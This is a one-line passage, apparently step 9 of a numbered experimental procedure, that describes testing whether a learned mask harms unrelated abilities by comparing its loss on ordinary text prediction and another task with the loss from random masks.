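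9. **Test unrelated abilities.** Apply the same mask to ordinary text prediction and to a task with other labels, and compare any loss with the loss from the random masks.
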